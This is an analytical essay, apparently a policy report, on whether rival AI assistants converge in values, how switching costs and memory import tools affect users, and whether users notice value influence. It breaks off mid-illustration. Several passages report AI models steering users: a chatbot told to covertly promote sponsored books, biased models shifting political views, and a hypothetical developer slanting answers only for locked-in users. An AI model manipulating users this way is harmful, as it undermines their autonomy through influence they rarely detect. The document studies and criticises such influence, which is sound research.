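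In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements come from a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short descriptions, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

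On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, while models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American average.

Kirgis concludes that these differences grow as models become more capable. But the evidence for growth mainly concerns the models' distance from the American average, and the more capable models generally moved away from it in the same direction, so they did not necessarily move away from one another. The results therefore support the claim that companies' models differ, but not that rivals will differ more as they improve. Kirgis calls the findings preliminary because the samples were small.

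*Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had more similar preferences. This is compatible with Kirgis's results if the more capable models are moving away from the human average in the same direction.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement. Ten models from nine companies repeatedly judged which of two people was morally better, each described by two acts. The researchers used these choices to rank 160 such descriptions. The average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.939.

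This result is consistent with the 70,000 disagreements. The acts ranged from extreme virtue to grave crime, so many of the comparisons were easy. A conservative and a socialist would probably also agree on most of them and still vote differently. The stress test, by contrast, was a search for hard cases. Together, the studies suggest that leading models broadly agree on right and wrong but often differ when good aims conflict.

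### An illustration: counting similar assistants as one

If some assistants have similar values, market shares by company understate the concentration of outlooks. Suppose, for illustration, that Gemini and Claude were so alike that they counted as one bloc. This would have the same effect on the HHI as a merger of their makers. Using Sensor Tower's shares, it would add 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or about 570 points, and raise the HHI from about 3,030 to about 3,600. Adding ChatGPT would give the bloc 84.4% of users and raise the HHI to more than 7,100.

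A more general formula allows for partial similarity. Let *p*ᵢ be the percentage share of assistant *i*, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity in values between assistants *i* and *j*, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The concentration of outlooks is the sum of *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ over every ordered pair, including each assistant paired with itself, where the similarity is 1. If different assistants have nothing in common, this sum is the ordinary HHI. If only Gemini and Claude overlap, with a similarity of 0.5, it is about 285 points higher than the ordinary HHI.

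No study provides the right figure for how similar rival assistants are. Gemini and Claude had similar profiles on Swedish politics but different priorities in the stress test. A correlation of 0.8 between two models' political positions also doesn't mean that 80% of their influence on a user would be the same.

The illustration matters less if one measures the market by sessions. ChatGPT dominates Graphite's session estimates, so combining Gemini and Claude would add less than 200 points. The illustration also measures only how widely outlooks are dispersed. Google and Anthropic could still change their assistants independently, so Baker would count them as two sources.

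### Why models converge

One likely cause of convergence is overlapping training data, since rival models learn from many of the same books, arguments and news stories. *Utility Engineering* suggests this is the probable reason for models' increasingly similar preferences, but does not test it.

There is better evidence that the first stage of training has a lasting effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reward models, which are models trained to predict people's preferences. Developers usually make a reward model by giving an existing language model further training, and these ten were based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had each one score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

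Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". One developer trained a reward model on each using the same human preferences, and the top answer was "Freedom" with Llama and "Love" with Gemma. The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before any later training. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

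This experiment directly shows a cause of difference, since Llama and Gemma came from different companies, but it also suggests how values could converge. Rival assistants built on the same base model, or on base models with very similar training data, may inherit the same leanings even if their later training differs.

Later training can also make models more alike. Parikh studied open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. For one of these, OLMo 3.1 32B, only 23% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. The share rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on example answers. Preference training and then reinforcement learning changed the share little, to 58% and then 57%.

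Part of this increase comes from models learning to answer questions at all. Parikh measured which of several common answers the base models considered most likely. The models already favoured the overall winner in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, so fine-tuning seems mostly to make models give answers they already favoured. These results are about naming trees and tools, and nobody has done the same stage-by-stage comparison for moral priorities across rival companies.

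Preference training may still reduce variety when people's tastes differ. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer they tested. Reward models predicted the ratings less accurately when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. If developers train assistants to please an average rater, the assistants may stop giving answers that some people love and others dislike.

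Assistants may also converge because they are trained on other models' outputs. Developers often use an existing model to write example answers because this is cheaper than paying people, and the new model can pick up the existing model's habits as well as its skills. Parikh found a possible trace of this in OLMo. When asked to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity", the most common choice across the 105 models. After supervised fine-tuning, "serendipity" became its most common answer. The fine-tuning data included a simulated random-word tool that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This may be a coincidence, since the word was rare in the data as a whole. Jiang and colleagues also name contamination from AI-written text as a possible cause, but the leading companies publish too little about their data for anyone to measure it.

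Shared benchmarks could have a similar effect. Developers advertise their scores on many of the same tests, and a test with one correct answer per question rewards models for agreeing. Agreement is desirable in arithmetic, but developers who trained for a high score on a moral benchmark such as ETHICS would teach their models the same moral verdicts. There seems to be no direct evidence of how much convergence benchmarks cause. Parikh observes that developers don't appear to optimise for any measure of variety, so they have no variety score to protect when a model becomes more conventional.

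Convergence is not inevitable. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3.2's answers were on average only about a third as likely as V3-0324's to be what other models would say. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while several recent Claude models became less so. After accounting for the mix of small and large models, Parikh found no clear trend across the major companies.

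### Why models still differ

Differences between developers' behaviour documents probably explain some of the differences in their assistants' priorities, but these documents leave many choices open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used three AI models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec. All five broke its rules in 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed little, and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. The researchers traced many of these cases to rules that conflicted or were open to interpretation.

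For example, the document tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid enabling harm. If a request could serve either legitimate research or a dangerous purpose, a model may break one rule by answering and another by refusing. The three judges often disagreed about what the document required. Differences between assistants may therefore come from how training happened to resolve these conflicts and ambiguities, rather than from a company's decisions. A user who chose an assistant after reading its behaviour document could still be surprised by its answers.

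Owners' aims can also create differences. Elon Musk founded xAI after complaining that other companies trained their assistants to be politically correct. Grok's more conservative answers in the Swedish study are consistent with his views, but the study can't show that his views caused them. Companies may give an assistant a distinctive character to attract particular customers, although the same commercial pressure can push them all towards what most users like.

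National rules are another source of difference. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", yet DeepSeek's model had much the same profile as Claude and Gemini on Swedish politics. Such rules may mainly affect subjects the government cares about, so two assistants could differ sharply about Taiwan but hardly at all about caring for a parent.

### Why correlated errors defeat a second opinion

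Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed its harms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluators, who are less accurate but make independent mistakes.

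Each firm may do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms together may hire worse people than if both had used the human evaluators. When they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the list. With independent rankings, it could find a good applicant the other firm had overlooked. An applicant the algorithm underrates is also likely to be rejected by both firms.

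People who consult several assistants face a related problem. Suppose each of two assistants gives bad advice on a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, both are wrong 8.2% of the time, so when one is wrong, the other has an 82% chance of being wrong too.

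Agreement between assistants then gives users too much confidence. If each assistant is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, two that agree are wrong 1.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, two that agree are wrong 8.5% of the time, which is hardly better than one assistant alone. A user who assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the risk about sevenfold. The 0.8 is only an assumption, because the similarity scores and correlations in the studies above don't measure how often models make the same moral mistakes.

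Parikh concludes that consulting three assistants is like drawing three samples from almost the same distribution. This may be too strong for moral questions, since Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that assistants differ in their priorities. Even for open-ended writing, Davey and colleagues found more variety between models than within one. A second opinion is therefore worth having, but it protects users least against a slant that all the assistants share. If all four of Barton's assistants favoured a yes vote in the referendum, comparing them would not reveal the slant.

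### When agreement reflects good judgment

Some agreement is welcome. Users lose nothing if every assistant condemns torture for fun. More capable models might also become more alike because they understand moral arguments better, much as good mathematics students converge on the right answer.

The human comparisons by Zhang, Chen and colleagues give this reply some support. The researchers asked 25 people to make ten of the moral comparisons they had given the models, and the majority agreed with the models every time. In the five comparisons where one person had clearly behaved better, 91% of individual choices matched the models'.

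The other five were harder. They compared someone who had done one extremely good thing and one minor wrong with someone who had done two small good things. All ten models favoured the first person, but people were divided, with 56% to 72% making the same choice. Even if the majority was right, an assistant that presented its verdict as obvious would hide a disagreement among reasonable people, and users would not discover it by switching to any of the other nine models.

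Good judgment also can't explain all convergence. When asked to name a tree, nearly every model gives oak, though maple would be just as good an answer. Whatever produces that uniformity may also affect moral answers. The shared preferences may not be good ones, either. *Utility Engineering* calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference few people would defend.

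Agreement between models is stronger evidence of good judgment if they reached it independently, which is less likely when their data and training methods are similar. Agreement is also more reassuring on questions where informed people agree than on those that divide them. The Swedish study used propositions from voter guides, which are designed to distinguish between parties, and most of the models still had similar profiles.

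## What it costs to leave an assistant

If rival assistants differ in outlook, users who dislike one can look for another, but they usually have to give something up when they leave. Little of what they lose is money, since even paying users can cancel.

### What a departing user loses

The most discussed loss is the assistant's memory of its user. An assistant can save facts such as the user's job, their children's names and how long they like answers to be, and use them in later conversations. These records tend to become more useful over time. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new memory system that keeps what ChatGPT remembers up to date, according to *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026). People who leave may also lose old conversations they wanted to consult or continue.

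Learning to use a new assistant is a much smaller obstacle, because most assistants work similarly. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the learning curve as slight and the saved context as the main hurdle.

Connections to other software can be harder to replace. With the user's permission, Gemini draws on Gmail, Photos and Search history in its answers, according to Google's *Make the switch*. Someone who leaves Gemini has to set up similar connections in the new assistant, if it offers them, or do without.

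Some people also grow attached to an assistant, as the protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that in a survey of American users, between 28% and 38% of each age group used an assistant for companionship. Not all of them will be attached to it, but those who are would lose something that transferring their files to a rival would not replace.

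Finally, employers, schools and device makers choose the assistant for some users. In Zou's survey, 20% of people who used Microsoft's Copilot had a plan from their employer or school, and only 8% paid for one themselves. An employee can use a different assistant at home but may have no choice at work. When the employer decides whether to change supplier, it will consider price, security and retraining, but it has little reason to consider how the assistant affects its employees' values.

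### How much influence a switching cost protects

Suppose that moving to a rival would be worth *g* dollars a month to a user, who expects to use the rival for *T* months and faces a switching cost of *S*. Leaving is worthwhile if:

*g* × *T* > *S*

If switching to a rival costs a user $30 and the user expects to stay there for 12 months, switching is worthwhile only if the user gains more than $2.50 a month. The developer can therefore influence the user's values in ways the user would pay up to $2.50 a month to avoid, without losing that user. If portability (the ability to take one's data to a rival) cuts the switching cost to $10, this limit falls to about $0.83 a month.

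Nobody seems to have measured what people would pay to avoid an assistant's influence on their values, but Zou measured something similar. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary plans, with the option of rejecting both. The plans differed in price and in how they treated conversations. Zou estimated that people would pay $2.97 a month to stop a developer training on their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored content in answers, and $11.20 to stop human reviewers reading what they wrote. If switching costs a user $30, that is $2.50 a month over a year, so a user who looks a year ahead should be willing to leave over any of the three. However, people may be less willing to act on such preferences than to state them, and sponsored content is much easier to describe in a survey than a gradual influence on someone's morals.

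The gain from leaving also depends on the alternatives, and is zero if the rival has the same slant. If the user's current assistant is better for other purposes, by an amount worth $5 a month, its developer can impose influence that the user would pay up to $7.50 a month to avoid. The developer can also impose more influence on users with short horizons. Someone who expects to change assistants again in three months would need to gain more than $10 a month to justify paying $30 now.

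Memory can make the switching cost grow. If each month of use adds $2, the cost reaches $30 after 15 months and $72 after three years. At $72, a user who looks 12 months ahead would stay despite influence they would pay up to $6 a month to avoid. A developer could therefore behave well toward new users and worse once they had more to lose by leaving.

The economist Paul Klemperer studied markets with this problem in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (1995), and surveyed the theory with Joseph Farrell in 2007. In the standard account, sellers offer bargains to attract new customers and charge them more once they are locked in. Zou cites both works for the conclusion that switching costs soften competition and entrench the leading firms. If a seller must charge everyone the same price, a high price earns more from existing customers but puts off new ones. New customers matter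 most while a market is growing. If the same holds for value influence, developers have more reason for restraint now than they will when almost everyone uses an assistant.

The theory applies imperfectly to values. An early bargain can make up for the higher prices a customer pays later. But if an assistant influences how its users vote, their neighbours also live under the resulting laws, and free service to the users does not compensate those neighbours.

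Developers can also slant answers for some users and not others. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 430 can leave at no cost and 570 each face a cost of $30. If the developer slants everyone's answers in a way that each user would pay $2 a month to avoid, the 430 have reason to leave, and the risk of losing them may deter the developer, which also protects the other 570. But if the developer slants answers only for the 570, none of them has enough reason to leave, because avoiding the slant for a year is worth $24 to each, less than the $30 cost of leaving. Personalisation helped users in the model by Collina and colleagues, where switching was free, but here it would hurt the users who are locked in. There seems to be no evidence that any developer does this, though an assistant's records of its users would help a developer identify those with the most to lose by leaving.

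### Trying a second assistant and relying on it

People who already use two assistants can shift questions from one to the other with almost no effort or expense, so surveys of how many people use more than one assistant give some idea of how many are free to move.

Zou's survey is the better of two from 2026. It covered 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the past month, recruited in June through the online panel Prolific. Zou, who works at the company Profound, weighted the answers by age and education to represent American AI users. Four in five had tried a second assistant. But when asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, including coding, personal advice and companionship, only about 43% named more than one.

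In the past month, 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Many people therefore know how to use a second assistant but seldom rely on it.

The 43% includes people who use a second assistant only for coding, so it doesn't measure how many hear more than one outlook on moral questions. It also leaves out people who use ChatGPT for every kind of task but check difficult personal questions with Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of those who used AI for coding, far above its overall share, which suggests that some people use a second assistant for technical work.

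The other survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), gives a higher figure. It collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology communities on Reddit and through professional networks. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers on this point, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 52.9% had used at least three. These figures are probably much higher than those for ordinary users, since developers were the largest occupational group and about 80% of respondents used AI daily. The question also counted any active use over six months, so the result is more comparable to Zou's figure for trying a second assistant than to the 43%.

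Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but some of their other results suggest otherwise. They asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%, which is $5 a month on a $20 plan. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. Some of those who would stay may think ChatGPT is worth the extra money. Still, only a fifth said they would go to a rival, and a price rise is much easier to notice than influence over users' values.

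The survey also found that people who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had used another assistant first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people get used to their first assistant and judge others by it. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because people who try a less famous assistant first may be harder to please. If the first explanation is right, an assistant can make leaving harder just by setting the user's standard for a good answer.

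### What the import tools move

In March 2026, Anthropic and Google introduced tools that reduce how much of an assistant's memory users lose when they switch to another. Anthropic launched its tool at the start of the month, when it also extended Claude's memory to free users, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to move memories between assistants. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, asking it to list every memory it has stored and anything else it has learned from past conversations. The user then pastes the list into Claude, which extracts the main points and saves them as separate entries for the user to review. A similar request gets Claude to write out its memories for use elsewhere.

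The tool doesn't transfer the conversations themselves. Anthropic calls it experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, though users can add them by hand. Those details could matter a lot to someone who asks about their marriage or an ageing parent.

Google's tool moves more, because Gemini accepts both a pasted summary and a person's whole chat history, as ZIP files of up to 5 gigabytes each, so the person can continue old conversations. But in April 2026, the tool was unavailable to people under 18, work and school accounts, and everyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models on them. It was still promoting the tool in November, in *ICYMI* (2026).

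OpenAI has only partly followed. In August 2026 it added an import function to ChatGPT's desktop app, but according to the technology site KOCPC, it imports only from Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Cursor, which are AI agents for programming and other work. It brings over instructions, settings, project folders, Claude Code's project memories and the last 30 days of chats. People can use it to move a work project, but not to transfer what they have told another assistant about their family.

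Users can still move a general memory into ChatGPT by hand. 蘇 (2026) explains how to do this from Claude in a September guide, *換AI不用重教一次！* ("switch AI without teaching it all over again"). The user downloads their Claude conversations, has Claude condense them into a file, uploads the file to ChatGPT, asks it to save the useful parts, and checks the result. Ordinary members of a company's Claude account need the account owner's help to download their conversations.

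It is currently easier to move memories out of ChatGPT than into it. This helps rivals win users from the market leader, but someone who spends six months with Claude and then wants to return to ChatGPT will have to move the new memories by hand.

These tools also depend on the old assistant and its developer. A memory list contains only what the assistant includes in its answer, and a chat history is available only if the developer lets users download it. A developer that wanted to keep its users could make either the list or the history less useful.

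### Lock-in, defaults and the European authorities

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, addressed this problem in a July 2026 opinion. Its English summary, *AI agents*, finds that keeping users' histories allows more personal service but also makes switching costly and difficult, which could lock users in. It recommends that people be able to change assistants "without significant loss of information or functionality", and urges companies to make data portable and to let rivals' assistants work with their other services.

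These recommendations are not binding. Most respondents to the Autorité's consultation wanted a stable set of rules, partly because new standards take a long time to develop, and the Autorité prefers to use existing law and non-binding guidance first. The part about functionality would also be harder to achieve than the part about information. Claude can learn from a file that its new user has a meeting on Tuesday, but it can't move the meeting without access to the user's calendar.

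Defaults are another obstacle. Someone whose phone came with Gemini may never compare it with anything else, even though installing a rival takes a minute. The Autorité therefore wants regulators to check whether people can in practice choose and use rivals to the built-in assistants. Defaults also weaken the claim that users consent to an assistant's influence.

Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could talk to several assistants there, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller ones such as Luzia, according to Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had changed its terms in October 2025 to bar companies whose main service on WhatsApp was AI, which left only its own Meta AI. The European Commission (2026) opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. *A rare show of force* (2026), by the law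 firm Houthoff, reports that Meta readmitted rivals for a fee in March 2026, but that the Commission treated this as equivalent to the ban.

On 9 June the Commission imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders to prevent serious harm during an investigation. Meta had five working days to restore AI assistants' access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, and must maintain it until the final decision, as Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* reports.

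The order lets WhatsApp users try a rival assistant without leaving the app. It restores rivals' earlier terms of access but doesn't give them the same prominence as Meta AI. It also doesn't help people move their memories from one assistant to another.

### Is switching nearly free?

Awan and colleagues point out that a user can switch assistants by opening another browser tab. The argument is good when a question needs little background. Users who care about values need to move only the questions that involve values. Someone who suspects that ChatGPT is slanting its answers about a referendum can put the same question to Claude without an import tool, and can keep using ChatGPT for other work.

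The opposing view is that memory makes assistants harder to leave than earlier software. Lena Slachmuijlder's essay *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, in the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), compares assistants with social media, which people found hard to leave because their friends were there and their feeds had adapted to them. Slachmuijlder argues that assistants are becoming hard to leave more quickly, because of what they learn about people's work, fears and ways of thinking. On this view, better rankings of assistants' safety will achieve little if people can't switch to a safer assistant without losing what their current one has learned about them.

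Comparing assistants to social media overstates how hard it is to leave in one respect, since assistants seem to lack network effects. An assistant's memories are also easier to move than much of what tied people to earlier software. They are largely ordinary sentences that the assistant will write out on request, whereas documents in a company's own file format could be hard to open in a rival program. The argument for deeper lock-in is more convincing as a prediction about agents that handle someone's email, calendar and purchases for years, which would be much harder to replace than a list of facts.

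Zou's survey suggests that switching costs are moderate at present. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate several reasons for staying with their main assistant. The lowest rating any group gave switching costs was 2.9, from Gemini's users, and the lowest for habit was 3.3, from Claude's users. People can easily misjudge switching costs before they try to move, but these ratings don't fit the claim that the costs are negligible.

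Leaving an assistant may be hardest for the users who most need that option, so the average difficulty of leaving matters less than who finds it hardest. People who occasionally ask for a recipe or a summary can leave easily, and their assistant probably has little effect on their values. People who have confided in one assistant every day for two years would lose far more by leaving, and that assistant has had far more opportunity to influence them.

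### Taking the old assistant's view along

An imported memory is partly the old assistant's account of its user. The blogger deepakness reports in *Gemini introduces import memory and chats feature* that Google asks the old assistant to go through past conversations and "sum up what you know about me". Gemini then starts with what Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data* calls a preliminary profile. Anthropic asks for the user's own words where possible, but also for anything the assistant has learned from past conversations, which can include its interpretations.

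Suppose Alice has spent a year with Ward's assistant, which favours professional care for the elderly. Its summary might record that she "considers family care unrealistic". She may never have said so, or may have said it only after months of slanted advice. If she imports the summary into Hearth's assistant, that assistant may treat this as her settled view and base its advice on it. The second opinion she gets would then be less independent of the first, even though the two developers have opposite biases.

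Alice can delete the entry if she notices it and recognises it as doubtful. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory to help people choose which conversations to take with them. Slachmuijlder explains that the tool flags potentially sensitive material, such as details about health, money or location. It does not check for views that an assistant may have encouraged.

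Portability therefore helps least when someone leaves because of the assistant's influence on their values. A user who moves to save money can import everything and cut the switching cost from $30 to $10, but one who distrusts the old assistant's influence has good reason to import only a few plain facts or nothing, and so may still face most of the $30.

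## Whether users can notice value influence

A user who distrusts an assistant's influence can leave without taking anything with them, but many users may never distrust it. In an informed exit, users leave because they reject an assistant's influence on their values. To do so, they must notice the influence, attribute it to the assistant, and judge it by a standard the assistant has not shaped.

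Suppose Alice uses the assistant from Ward, the developer that favours professional care. To leave because of the assistant's influence on her values, she has to notice that its answers favour professional care. If she thinks less of family care than she did a year ago, she has to realise that the assistant contributed to the change, rather than attribute it all to a tiring winter or a talk with her sister. She also has to think the change was for the worse, which is difficult if she judges it by her new views.

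### Advice as a credence good

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Shoppers can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use. Car repair is a typical case, because a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. The customer may still worry about this after paying the bill (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

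Similarly, Alice could read every word of slanted advice and miss the slant, because it may lie in what the advice stresses or leaves out. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans discuss politics with versions of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In a task about dividing a city's budget, the three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different subjects. The conservative version emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one education and a more equal society. A reader could accept each point as fair and still not notice what was missing.

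Advice about values is harder to judge than a car repair for two reasons. A second mechanic could check whether the car needed a new part, but well-informed people disagree about how much children owe their parents. Advice about values can also change what a person wants, and so how they judge the advice, while a repair doesn't change what the driver wants from a car.

The closest experimental evidence is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. For some people, the assistant argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time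 and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they hadn't learned which to trust.

Someone who uses an assistant for years has more chance to learn than people did in five short conversations, and will catch some of its factual mistakes. But the study's questions had correct answers that the researchers could reveal. Nobody can reveal the correct answer to Alice's question about her father, so she will never get that feedback, however long she uses the assistant.

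### How often people notice

Even commercial steering is hard to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to keep, from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot that was told to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, but only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, only 14.6% reported noticing bias, though fewer people (40.7%) chose a sponsored book.

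Users who noticed the openly promotional chatbot's promotion usually identified the favoured books correctly. The main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. A slant on moral questions should be harder to identify, since it has no equivalent of a sponsored book.

Political slant is probably the easiest kind of value influence to recognise, because people already know what left-wing and right-wing views sound like. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, 54% of those who talked with a biased model said it was likely or definitely biased. The rest said it was not, so guessing would have produced about 50%. Participants who recognised the bias moved about as far towards the model's side as those who didn't, but the sample may have been too small to show a difference. In newer autocomplete experiments led by Williams-Ceci, people tended not to see the suggestions as biased or to notice that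 their own opinions had changed, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

People are much better at noticing slant when they compare answers side by side. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The respondents compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025).

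These results show that people can perceive slant even when it favours their own side. However, the researchers had told participants to look for it and given them something to compare. Someone who asks one assistant about a strike has neither advantage. Hall also warns that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, or the reverse, so perceived slant isn't proof of real slant.

### Mistakes about the source of a change

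People who know that their views have changed may still misjudge the cause. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate algorithm and a biased one, and later reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. But the biased algorithm had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had improved their accuracy.

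*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar error among people who read both AI summaries and user reviews. In about 28% of cases, the summary influenced a person more, but the person gave more credit to the reviews. The opposite error occurred in about 5% of cases. Participants may have reported what they thought should influence them, since other customers' experiences seem like a better reason than a machine's summary. The same habit would lead Alice to credit her sister with a change that came partly from Ward.

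### Whether warnings help

Telling people about a slant could make up for their failure to notice it, but warnings have had mixed results. In the autocomplete experiments, the suggestions shifted opinions even among participants who were warned before or after the task that the AI was biased. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning lowered the share choosing promoted books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

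Other warnings have worked better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people making medical decisions were less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions or pick up its bias when they were told mainly how often it erred instead of how often it was right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that the model was biased against their party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28% and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Partisan warnings had significantly more effect than a message about general bias that developers try to correct, so a specific reason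 for distrust may matter.

The reduced willingness to use AI is the best sign in these studies that awareness could lead to exit. But the participants believed what the researchers told them about ChatGPT and hadn't detected anything themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists, so the warning made people resist accurate information. If users leave because of what they hear about an assistant, a false accusation may drive away as many of them as a true one.

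### Preferences that the assistant has shaped

If Alice learns exactly how Ward's assistant changed her mind, she may be glad that it did. In the e-book experiment, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and they chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points, from roughly a third, so most of those who had wanted their book still did.

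The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences like this adaptive, meaning that people come to want only what they can get, without realising why. A user who finds it too much trouble to leave Ward, and gradually decides that its outlook is sensible, resembles the fox.

Elster's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Most users are less like the fox, because they can switch to a rival assistant. Elster thought that if people are free to do otherwise, their wants can't be the product of having no alternative. But an assistant can change its users' preferences even when they have many alternatives, by supplying the considerations from which they form a view. Removing every switching cost would therefore keep users from adapting their preferences to a lack of alternatives,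 but it wouldn't prevent this other kind of influence.

Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Preferences that people have only adapted to their circumstances tend to reverse when the circumstances change, while those learned from experience tend to last. Users could try to test for this by not consulting the assistant for a month and seeing whether their old view returns. The result would be hard to interpret, because the old view might return only because the user had forgotten a good argument, and the new one might persist only because the user had become used to it.

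L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change the person making them. Paul imagines people deciding whether to become vampires. Everyone who has become one says life is better now, but the change also alters what a person values, so their testimony doesn't settle whether a human should become one too. Having a first child raises the same difficulty, because people can't know beforehand what it will be like, and afterwards they judge it by the preferences they have as parents. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

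Using a chatbot for a year changes a person much less than becoming a parent does, but satisfied users are in some ways like Paul's vampires. If an assistant has moved their values towards its own, their approval of that influence is partly a result of it. They also never face Paul's question, because nobody asks them on the first day whether they want to become someone who agrees with Ward. The theorems about competing developers assume that Alice's goals are fixed, so they don't address this problem.

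### A user who drifts

An illustration with invented numbers shows how drift could prevent informed exit. Let the distance between a user's outlook and an assistant's run from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely opposed). The user starts at 0.6 and would leave over any distance above 0.5, but chose the assistant for its price and doesn't yet know its outlook. Every six months, the user reviews the choice and sees the distance accurately. Meanwhile, the user drifts 5% closer each month, so the distance after *t* months is:

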